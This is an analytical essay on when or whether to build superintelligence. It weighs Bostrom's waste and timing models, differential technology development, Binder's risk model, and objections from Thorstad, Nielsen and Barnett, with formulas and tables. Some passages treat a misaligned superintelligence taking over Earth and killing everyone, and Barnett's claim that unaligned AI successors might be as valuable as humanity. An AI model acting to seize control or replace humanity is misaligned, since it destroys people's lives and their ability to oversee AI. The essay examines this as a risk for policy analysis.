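The table assumes that people who give up superintelligence stay on Earth forever. The 2003 calculation doesn't require this. The computing estimate depends on nanotechnology and planet-sized computers, while the biological estimate depends only on people being able to travel to other stars and live there. Bostrom doesn't list superintelligence as a condition for either.

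In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes that machine intelligence, together with technologies such as advanced nanotechnology, should make colonizing space economical. He describes probes that would fly to a planet, build a factory there and launch copies of themselves toward other stars. Such a probe would need very capable software, since nobody on Earth could guide it from light years away. It is much less clear whether that software would need to surpass people in nearly every intellectual field.

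The completion conjecture suggests that humanity might reach other stars without superintelligence. If research continues, we should eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, and interstellar travel is surely one of them. Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical technologies will ever arrive whether they mean in fifty years, two hundred or ten thousand. The same question applies to anyone who thinks that human engineers with ordinary computers could never reach another star.

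Let r be the probability that humanity reaches this cosmic future without ever building superintelligence. If the future is equally good by either route and so large that nothing else matters, F is about r × S. The value of success then drops out, as it did for the option of building later, and forgoing is better whenever:

p > 1 − r

If r is 10%, humanity should forgo superintelligence whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 90%. Even if r is 0.1%, the threshold is 99.9%, which is far below any threshold in the table. The table's extreme results come from setting r at almost exactly zero, and it is hard to see how anyone could be certain that r is that low.

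This weakens the waste argument without defeating it. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, relinquishment would still need a better than 90% chance of getting people to the stars by other means, and there are good reasons to think its chance is lower. People would have to survive a long period of background risk without a superintelligence to help them. They might also need a world authority to enforce the ban. Bostrom points out that in the past, a country that stopped growing eventually faced pressure or invasion from neighbors that hadn't. A single world order would have no such rivals, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt. A government powerful enough to suppress one technology forever could easily suppress others, including those needed for spaceflight.

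### Why the order of technologies matters

Bostrom accepts that dangerous technologies will probably arrive, so instead of relinquishing them he proposes influencing when they arrive. Much of the danger comes in the interval between the arrival of a weapon and the arrival of a defense against it. People can shorten that interval by speeding up the defense or delaying the weapon, and there is no interval if the defense comes first. This can work even if humanity is certain to develop every possible technology eventually.

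Sandberg illustrates the idea with vaccines. He sees no strong reason why they had to come after long sea voyages. If they had been invented earlier, they could have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. Bostrom adds that timing determines what kind of society receives an invention. If civilization is gradually getting better at handling dangerous discoveries, it should put off the worst ones.

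In 2002 Bostrom applied this reasoning to superintelligence and concluded that humanity should want it early. He thought people would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what." Once it existed, it could reduce other dangers by advising governments and speeding up the design of defenses against nanobots. Nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed a possible exception for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by "uploading," or transferring a human mind to a computer, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

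A simple calculation illustrates his argument. Suppose humanity will develop both superintelligence and nanotechnology, and only the order is undecided. Launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction, and nanotechnology carries a 30% risk unless a superintelligence is there to manage it. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving both. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

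But the best order depends on the size of the risks. Suppose that nanotechnology carries only a 5% risk, and that safety research in the meantime lowers the risk from superintelligence to 10%. Developing nanotechnology first gives a 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, chance of survival, which is better than 80%. With these figures, waiting improves the chance of survival whenever it lowers the risk from superintelligence below about 16%. The same principle can therefore justify either hurrying superintelligence or slowing it down.

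Both calculations assume that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Nielsen finds that "not obvious at all," since superintelligence might help those who want to build weapons more than those who want to stop them. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential development, and he wonders whether Bostrom's view reflected the worries of the time, when nanotechnology received more attention than AI. Even so, he is coming to think it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop adequate protection, a prospect he calls unsettling. Sandberg reports that AI safety researchers still disagree about whether the dangers of staying in today's world are a reason to move quickly.

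Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, this time focusing on technologies that raise or reduce existential risk. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university outline of the book's central arguments, shows how the principle can count against superintelligence itself. If extinction is a plausible default result of building it, superintelligence is one of the technologies to slow.

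The outline also includes an argument from the book against slowing down. The argument is that society needs a long period of serious preparation, but will begin to prepare only when a large research effort makes superintelligence look like a real prospect. An effort that starts early has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more time to prepare. Researchers should therefore start soon. Whatever its merits in 2014, this argument supports starting early but not finishing early. Several companies are now openly trying to build superintelligence, so the effort that was supposed to get society to prepare is well underway, and going faster would leave less time for preparation.

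Human cognitive enhancement raises a similar question about which technology should come first. According to the same outline, the book treats enhancement as a danger, because it is one path to superintelligence, and as a protection, because smarter people would be better at working out how to control a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the protective effect when they propose to stop AI development and enhance researchers first. Their plan is therefore a form of differential development, although it requires a far more drastic slowdown than Bostrom has called for.

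### From a principle to a policy

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the principle for governments and research funders. They recommend looking at technologies as a portfolio and asking how some could reduce the risks from others. It may then make sense to delay or halt the risky ones and favor three kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg, a co-author, explains in his own chapter. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm, and Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags. Substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk.

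Solar power is a good example of a substitute. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, and solar power is rapidly becoming competitive with fossil fuels. A good enough substitute reduces demand for the dangerous technology, which makes a ban easier to enforce or even unnecessary. For superintelligence, the closest equivalent would be narrow AI systems that design drugs or diagnose diseases. In the threshold formula, such a substitute raises F and strengthens the case for giving up superintelligence, whereas safety research lowers p and weakens that case.

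Sandbrink and colleagues don't offer the approach as a replacement for wider regulation. The approach requires foreseeing what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives, and they conclude that both are "sometimes viable." The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps its basic advice.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a related idea in 2023 under the name "d/acc." The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for "defensive," though he also uses it for "decentralized," "democratic" and "differential." Buterin wants faster progress in areas such as vaccines, clean indoor air, computer security and tools that help people judge what is true. He also wants protection that doesn't require everyone to trust a powerful central authority. That concern is much less prominent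 in Bostrom's version, and Bostrom's 2002 list of broadly protective technologies included surveillance.

Buterin emphasizes building things, but he doesn't rule out restraint. In 2025 he suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous.

### Telling protection from danger

Differential development can work only if people know which technologies are protective. Nielsen gives several examples of informed people disagreeing about this. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts feared that it would make an American first strike more likely by reducing the threat of retaliation. Some people tell Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, because they may help humans keep up with AI. Others say they are obviously dangerous, because companies or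 governments might use them to control people.

Even experts with strong incentives to predict a technology's effects can fail. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist who worked out in the 1960s how surfaces could avoid reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easiest when a technology acts directly on one problem and hardest when it has many uses and indirect effects. If so, AI's effects are especially hard to predict, because it has more uses than almost any other technology. Some predictions are still easy. For example, quantum computers will threaten most current encryption, and researchers are already developing encryption that can resist them.

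AI safety research raises the same difficulty because it can also make AI more capable. Training language models on human ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and then helped turn them into popular products such as ChatGPT. Better products attract more money and may bring superintelligence closer.

Safety research can still be useful, but its value also depends on how much it speeds up development. Suppose that other safety work lowers the transition risk by one percentage point each year. A new technique lowers the risk by three points but also brings superintelligence two years closer. Overall, the risk falls by one point, so the technique is worth having. If it brought superintelligence four years closer, it would raise the risk by one point. Some safety research, such as work on detecting deception in AI systems, may do little to speed development, and a supporter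 of differential development should generally prefer it.

The people who build dangerous systems also have to use the safety technique. Nielsen points out that making one AI respect human values does nothing to ensure that an enemy's AI will. Sandberg cites the precedent of the American military, which was slow to properly use the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, partly out of resentment, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

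### Whether slowing a technology is a form of relinquishment

Differential development includes slowing some technologies, which seems to bring back the problem that Bostrom raised against bans. Rival countries and companies that would break a ban on superintelligence would have much the same reasons to break a rule to develop it more slowly. Also, when Sandbrink and colleagues suggest halting a technology, they are recommending relinquishment for as long as the halt lasts.

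Nielsen accepts the overlap and would include bans among the tools of differential development. Bostrom partly accepts it too, since he advises researchers not to work on biological weapons or laser enrichment at all. But slowing a technology is easier than eliminating it. A slowdown can do some good even if a few people cheat, because higher costs and fewer researchers still delay the technology. A slowdown also doesn't have to be permanent.

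Speeding up defensive technology is easier still, because it doesn't need everyone's cooperation. Sandberg describes this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ninety-nine out of a hundred funders wrongly turn down a defensive project, the remaining one can still pay for it.

Bostrom says that differential development can "buy a little time" but doesn't by itself solve the problem when protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. MIRI's researchers think superintelligence is such a case. If they are right, the dangerous technology would still arrive before the protection even with a modest slowdown and more safety research, so the slowdown would have to be close to a ban.

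The Future of Life Institute's conditional prohibition fits within differential development more easily than its name suggests, because it puts protection first. Bostrom's argument from waste has little force against it if the conditions are eventually met. His argument from infeasibility applies more strongly the longer the prohibition has to last.

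## The case for a long delay when future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should care much more about whether humanity ever settles the galaxies than about when, even if trillions of potential lives are lost every second. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settling them by only years or decades. He therefore makes reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four."

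The paper is about technological progress in general. Applied to superintelligence, its reasoning is an argument against both rushing to launch it and giving it up forever. Waiting a thousand years for a safer launch would lose almost none of the future's potential value, but people would lose nearly all of it by never launching if they can't reach the stars any other way.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

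According to Bostrom, a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. He doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

Suppose that a successful civilization could last until a fixed date T years from now, and that each year of it is equally valuable. Launching superintelligence today carries a risk p of extinction, so the expected length of that civilization is (1 − p) × T. Waiting D years lowers the risk by d but uses up D of the available years, which makes the expected length (1 − p + d) × (T − D). The two are equal when:

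D = T × d / (1 − p + d)

If T is one billion years, p is 10% and d is one percentage point, the break-even delay is 1 billion × 0.01/0.91, or about 11 million years. With the same T and d, the delay is at least 10 million years whatever the starting risk, and much longer when that risk is very high. For example, cutting the risk from 99% to 98% doubles the chance of success, so it is worth waiting up to half a billion years.

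The table compares several policies on these assumptions. The last row uses the earlier estimate for people who never leave Earth.

| Policy | Expected years of cosmic civilization |
|---|---|
| Launch now at a 10% risk | 900 million |
| Wait 1,000 years, then launch at 9% | 910 million |
| Wait 5 million years, then launch at 9% | 905 million |
| Wait 20 million years, then launch at 9% | 892 million |
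| Never launch and stay on Earth | The equivalent of about five minutes |

A ten-year delay needs to lower the risk of extinction by only about one part in 110 million to be worthwhile. The exact assumptions about the future don't matter much. If a civilization spreading through space grew in value with the cube of its age, a delay would remove its most valuable years, but lowering the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of up to about 2.8 million years.

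The Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, has a reference entry on Bostrom's concept that reaches a similar result from cosmology. Its estimate, based on a 2013 post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that a universe about 10 billion years old probably loses no more than one part in 10 billion of its usable value each year. A decade of delay then loses about a billionth of everything attainable, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

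Bostrom's conclusion can hold if the future is discounted mildly, but not at the rates economists commonly use. If each year counted for 1% less than the year before, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about 13 months.

### Waiting in a dangerous world

The calculation also assumes that nothing else destroys humanity during the wait. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years and less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving for ten thousand. A constant background risk has the same mathematical effect as a discount rate, because each year of waiting makes it less likely that anyone will survive to benefit. At 0.1% a year, one percentage point of safety justifies a delay of about 11 years, rather than 11 million.

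A longer delay can still be worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than one point. Finding the best length requires comparing what each extra year gains with what it loses, as Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) does. Bostrom describes it as a minimalist model that trades background risk against transition risk. Economists make the same distinction. For example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) treats "state risk" and "transition risk" separately.

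Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence secures humanity's future, while an unaligned one causes extinction. Success is so valuable that whatever happens before it hardly matters, so the only aim is to maximize the chance of success. Let b be the yearly background risk and p(t) the transition risk if people launch after t years. To succeed, humanity has to survive until the launch and then survive the launch itself:

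Chance of success = e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor and raises the second. The overall chance rises as long as:

(yearly fall in transition risk) / (1 − p) > b

Waiting is better than launching as long as the yearly fall in transition risk, divided by the chance that a launch would succeed, is greater than the background risk.

Suppose the transition risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 5% a year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. At first, the transition risk falls by one percentage point a year. Relative to the 80% chance of success, that is a gain of 1.25% a year, far above the 0.1% background risk, so people should wait. The gain shrinks as the transition risk falls, and waiting stops being worthwhile when 0.05 × p/(1 − p) equals 0.001, where p is the transition risk. That happens at a risk of about 2%, after about 46 years.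 Humanity has a 4.5% chance of dying out during the wait, but its overall chance of success rises from 80% to 93.6%.

Forty-six years is tiny compared with 10 million, but it is much longer than the delays Bostrom usually favors in his 2026 paper. With the same transition risk and safety progress, launching immediately is the best choice in his basic model, which counts only existing people. The results differ because the two views count different losses from waiting. Bostrom assumes that existing people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, and each death is a permanent loss for someone who counts only them. For someone who counts future generations equally, the main drawback of waiting is the 0.1% chance of extinction.

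Bostrom left the analysis of future generations for later work. Haggstrom objects that this leaves out anyone who cares about those generations, and that a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that work is finished. He argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first.

### When to stop waiting

The best delay depends heavily on both rates. Every row below starts with a 20% transition risk.

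| Yearly background risk | Yearly fall in transition risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 92 years | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 46 years | 2% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 5% | Under 4 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 18 years | 0.5% | 97.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 79 years | 9.1% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | None | None | 20% | 80% |

With safety progress at 5%, people should launch immediately if the background risk is above 1.25% a year. Few estimates are that high. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes this kind of reasoning, cites Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of total existential risk this century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is about 0.18% a year. It includes the danger from AI, so the background risk should be lower. But even if all of it were background risk, the best delay would be about 35 years.

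Background risk can also change during the wait. Treaties that reduced it from 0.1% to 0.01% would double the best delay. But Bostrom fears that systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. If so, pausing at that point would mean waiting under a higher background risk than today's.

If safety progress stops for good, there is no more reason to wait. Suppose that in the 46-year example, researchers run out of ideas after 20 years, when the transition risk is 7.4%. Launching at that point gives a 90.8% chance of success. If people keep waiting for improvements that never come, another 127 years of background risk will lower that chance to 80%, where it started.

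Slow progress on safety can also end the case for waiting, and the pace needed to justify waiting rises as AI gets safer. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a transition risk of 20% has to fall by only 0.4% of its current value each year to justify more delay. A risk of 5% has to fall by 1.9%, and a risk of 1% by 9.9%. So even someone who thinks about billions of years shouldn't wait until AI is certain to be safe.

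The yearly test identifies the best moment to launch only if progress slows steadily, so it can fail during a temporary lull. Suppose the risk is stuck at 20%, but a new method will halve it in 30 years. Under the yearly test, launching now looks best, because waiting another year wouldn't lower the risk. But if humanity waits for the method, it has a 97% chance of surviving until then and a 90% chance of a safe launch, or about 87% overall, compared with 80% if it launches now. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on a similar improvement when they propose to wait for genetically enhanced researchers.

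The model also implies that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence. Never launching it is then the worst policy, however dangerous a launch would be. This conclusion assumes that there is no other way to make the world safe, the same assumption that produced the extreme numbers in the waste argument.

The second result is that the acceptable risk depends on who decides. A government that fears its own destruction in a nuclear war may face a background risk close to 1% a year. According to the table, it would launch at a 16.7% transition risk, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 2%. Binder points out that spreading safety techniques could therefore backfire. A technique that lowered the risk from 25% to 15% might persuade such a government to launch decades too early.

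### If the delay never ends

In practice, a delay might become permanent, whereas in the examples so far people always launched once waiting was no longer worthwhile. Let c be the chance that this happens, and suppose that permanent delay is worth almost nothing compared with success. In the 46-year example, waiting has a 93.6% × (1 − c) chance of success, which is better than 80% only if c is below about 15%.

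The limit is much stricter for smaller safety gains. A delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% is a mistake if it has more than about a 1.1% chance of becoming permanent. Someone who accepts the 10-million-year claim should therefore worry almost as much about a permanent ban as about a failed launch. But a delay that would cut the risk from 90% to 50% is worthwhile even with a 79% chance of becoming permanent.

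Bostrom suggests how a temporary pause might become permanent. Like a swimmer who keeps balking at cold water, people could decide each time a launch date arrives that it is too soon. This can happen even if everyone is consistent, because the people in charge may usually be neither very old nor very sick, and such people have personal reasons to wait a few more decades. By then, others in the same position will have replaced them.

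He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless postponement, so the danger depends on who imposes the pause. A leading company can pause for extra precautions only until a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it comes out of a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent because development couldn't continue anywhere else.

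A pause in developing or using a technology can be temporary, or it can lead to the technology being abandoned. Biologists agreed to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety rules. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium and went on to close all its reactors.

The fear that a ban would become permanent is somewhat at odds with Bostrom's other objection, that somebody will eventually break it. A ban that collapses after two centuries isn't permanent, and on the 10-million-year arithmetic a two-century delay loses almost nothing. But background risk makes a very long ban nearly as bad as a permanent one. At 0.1% a year, humanity has an 18% chance of dying out in two centuries and a 63% chance in ten centuries. If a ban collapses, whoever was willing to cheat may also be the one who launches superintelligence.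 The case for delay therefore best supports a pause of decades with some arrangement for ending it. In one of the limited agreements Bostrom considers, the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check.

### How safe the future has to become

The 10-million-year figure depends on the assumption that a successful civilization would last about a billion years. Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high today have trouble defending that assumption.

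*High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk r of extinction. The expected number of future centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is four at a risk of 20% and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. If people can halve the risk in their own century but can't affect later ones, doing so is worth half a century of human life, whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel out.

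The same model shows what one percentage point of transition risk is worth if later centuries remain dangerous.

| Risk per century after success | Expected future | Value of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 years | 4 years |
| 1% | 9,900 years | 99 years |
| 0.1% | About 100,000 years | About 1,000 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 1 billion years | About 10 million years |

Bostrom's figure holds only if the risk is about as low as in the last row. Ord puts the risk from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000 over the next century, which is a thousand times too high for that.

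Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, also faults many calculations for using cumulative risk instead of the risk in a particular period. Bostrom's percentage point has this problem because it is a reduction in the total risk of never settling the galaxies, while a safer launch removes only one danger and may leave many later ones.

This criticism doesn't change the 46-year delay. Later risk shortens the expected future by the same proportion whether people launch now or in 46 years, so it cancels out of the comparison. But later risk does matter when we weigh future generations against people alive today. At Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day, about 2.9 billion people would die during a 46-year delay, and a successful launch might have saved many of them. The delay raises the chance of success by 13.6 percentage points. If success means a billion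 years of civilization, the delay adds an expected 136 million years, and the deaths barely affect the total. If success still leaves a risk of 0.1% a year, the expected future is only about 1,000 years and the delay adds 136 years, a gain small enough that billions of deaths are no longer negligible in comparison.

Many people who worry about existential risk answer that humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer if it survives. Thorstad accepts that this would rescue the argument if the dangerous period were short and later risk very low. Suppose risk is 20% a century and people cut this century's risk by a tenth. They gain the equivalent of 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts for fifty centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily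 on staying alive makes sense if the danger lasts for a weekend, but if it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time that remains.

He doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Growing wisdom is too vague an answer, and even complete political unity would give governments only limited extra reason to act. India and China each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence able to take over Earth.

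Thorstad explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the risks. That possibility matters most in a debate about superintelligence, and Binder's model assumes it. People who share Thorstad's doubts about every other way of ending the time of perils, but think an aligned superintelligence would end it, have a strong reason to build one eventually and to be very careful when they do.

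The case for a long delay doesn't require certainty that the future will be long. If there is a 1% chance that success leads to a billion-year future, the expected future is at least 10 million years, and lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds at least 100,000 expected years. The size of the gain then depends on an unlikely but enormously valuable outcome, and some philosophers think such outcomes shouldn't carry so much weight.

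### Whether AI successors would count

All these calculations assign a value of zero to a failed launch. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, thinks utilitarians aren't justified in assuming this. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxies itself, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody on Earth to do so. If the resulting AIs were conscious and lived good lives, an impartial utilitarian couldn't object that they weren't human.

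Barnett agrees that the killing would be terrible for the people who died. But he likens the replacement of humanity to the way each generation replaces the last, and he thinks the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that utilitarianism doesn't support. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he considers three moral views and concludes that significantly delaying advanced AI to align it is clearly good under only one of them, which he finds uncompelling.

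The threshold arithmetic can include this objection. Let a be the value of a civilization of misaligned AIs as a fraction of the value of success. A launch is then worth (1 − p) × S + p × a × S, which has the same effect as reducing the risk from p to p × (1 − a). If a is 50%, a 20% risk of losing control counts as a 10% risk, and the best delay in the earlier example falls from 46 years to 33. If a is 90%, the best delay is about five months, and above that it is zero. Barnett's objection therefore removes the case for delay in this example only if AI successors would be at least nearly as valuable as a successful human future. If they would create vast suffering, a is negative and the delay should be longer.

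There are reasons to expect a future controlled by unaligned AI to have low value. The machine in Bostrom's example, which turns the solar system into a calculating device, might fill the galaxies with computers that feel nothing. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that the kind of beings a civilization creates may matter much more than their number. The commenter also thinks that other people who reflect carefully on their values are more likely than unaligned AIs to reach conclusions like the commenter's own, which is a reason to prefer a future that people control.

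Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend delay by arguing that AIs won't be conscious or will cause great suffering, but says that people rarely provide evidence for either claim. Without such evidence, he thinks an AI civilization could as easily turn out better than ours as worse, and that we should suspend judgment. Other people simply want humanity to continue. They would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even though nobody would die sooner. That is a good reason for delay, but it supports Barnett's claim that the reason isn't utilitarian.

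Suspending judgment about the value of an AI civilization doesn't necessarily favor launching now. Suppose a, that value relative to success, is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its average is 1, so launching at a 20% risk has an expected value of S, and making AI safer seems to gain nothing. But if research could quickly settle which value is right, people could launch at once if a is 2, for an expected value of 1.2 × S, and wait 46 years if a is 0, for 0.936 × S. The average is about 1.07 × S, so even someone with no preference for humans would have a reason to wait for the answer, provided it came soon.

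## The case for early development when only people alive today count

A large share of the people now alive would die during a 46-year wait. Their deaths barely affect a calculation that includes a billion years of future generations, but they matter enormously if only existing people count. Bostrom analyzes the question from this second perspective in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which readers were debating online by February 2026.

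The 2026 paper adds arithmetic to an older idea. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, includes the point that the person-affecting view favors speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

### Surgery instead of roulette

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," since aging and disease will kill everyone now alive within a few decades. He therefore prefers to compare developing superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. Without a bypass operation, his patient can expect to live only several more months, while a successful one would add many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate,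 how much better life would be afterward, and whether a more skillful surgeon might soon be available. Each of these factors has a counterpart in the decision about superintelligence, with waiting for a better surgeon, for example, corresponding to waiting for safety research.

The comparison with surgery makes humanity's situation look more urgent than it is, because the average person has about forty years left, not several months. It also omits a difference that most people would care about, since a patient who dies on the operating table leaves behind a family and a world that carries on, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence would leave nobody.

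That omission is deliberate, because the paper covers only the interests of existing people. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks these matter but would obscure simpler points. And he treats the launch as a single event, although superintelligence might arrive through many small advances.

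### Now or never

The 97% threshold comes from the simplest model, which has only two options: launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people in the model have 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that risk stayed the same every year, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

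In the threshold formula, S is therefore 1,400 and F is 40, which gives 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because success would add so many years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because aging proved too hard to cure, people would have 60 years left after a successful launch, and the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Better lives would also raise the threshold. If each year after a successful launch were twice as good as a year now, it would be 98.6% with the original gain in lifespan and 66.7% with the 20-year gain.

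The 97% figure refers to the chance that everyone dies. The chance that superintelligence has the wrong goals may be higher, because some people might survive a misaligned superintelligence. Bostrom therefore suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100% on his assumptions.

All these figures also assume that everyone shares in the benefits, which some readers of the paper doubted. If only one person in ten received the longer life and the rest lived out their ordinary 40 years, success would be worth an average of 176 years per person, and the threshold would drop to 77%. If only one in a hundred benefited, the threshold would be about 25%.

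### How long to wait

Few people face a choice between now and never, so the next model lets humanity wait while safety research lowers the transition risk. If the launch takes place after t years, an average person's expected remaining life is:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t)) × 1/m1

The first part counts the years that people live during the wait. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by the long life that follows. The wait that makes the total as large as possible is:

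t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the best number of years to wait.
- p0 is the transition risk if the launch takes place today.
- r is the continuous rate at which safety progress lowers that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
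- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help and the best choice is to launch immediately.

If the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × (0.025 + 0.105), or about 0.065, and the bottom is about 0.0243. The ratio is 2.68, and dividing its logarithm, 0.987, by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. By then the risk is about 19%. Launching immediately would give people an expected 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910. After 30 years the risk would be only 2%, but more than half of today's people would have died, and the average would be about 668 years, less than with an immediate launch.

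The plan also stays consistent as time passes. After one year the risk is 45%, and the same formula gives a further wait of 8.4 years. So people who follow this model won't postpone the launch forever, as long as safety research keeps its pace.

The table gives the best waits for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
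| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a typo that a commenter found by rerunning the model.

The longest waits occur when the risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. With faster progress, a shorter wait is enough. The top row includes the result that most alarms Haggstrom, an immediate launch at a 95% risk of killing everyone. That row assumes the risk will never fall, so waiting would not make a launch safer, and launching immediately gives people an expected 70 years of life, compared with 40 without a launch.

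Under the timing formula, assuming that success brings far more than 1,400 years of life barely changes the best time to launch. One commenter thought the figure was arbitrary and that a much larger one would favor immediate launch in nearly every case. But raising it to a million years in the 50% example shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because once the gain in lifespan is very large, the aim is already to maximize the chance of living to receive it. A much smaller gain has more effect. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the best wait would be 19.5 years.

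### Same risks, opposite advice

The case that earlier produced a 46-year wait had a transition risk of 20%, falling at a continuous rate of 5% a year. Here the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.075/0.0243, or about 0.62. Since this is below 1, people should launch immediately. Waiting one year would lower the risk by about one percentage point, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime, and the average person's expected remaining life would fall from 1,120 years to 1,107.

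The first year of waiting raises the chance of success by 1.25% in relative terms. That gain far exceeds the 0.1% background risk, which is the relevant comparison for someone who counts future generations. But it is only half the 2.5% death rate among existing people, which is what matters when only they count. The exact formula also includes a tiny correction for the years people enjoy during the wait. A 46-year wait would raise humanity's chance of success from 80% to 93.6%, but it would cut the expected remaining life of people alive today from 1,120 years to about 460, because roughly two-thirds of them would die before the launch.

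The person-affecting calculation is much like the one the selfish actors make in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, except that it averages over eight billion people.

The case for immediate launch depends on the model's 2.5% annual death rate. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population, which is less than a third of the model's rate. A constant 2.5% rate does give people an average of 40 more years, but this requires young people to die as often as old people. That puts far too many deaths in the first few decades, which are the ones that matter when deciding whether to wait.

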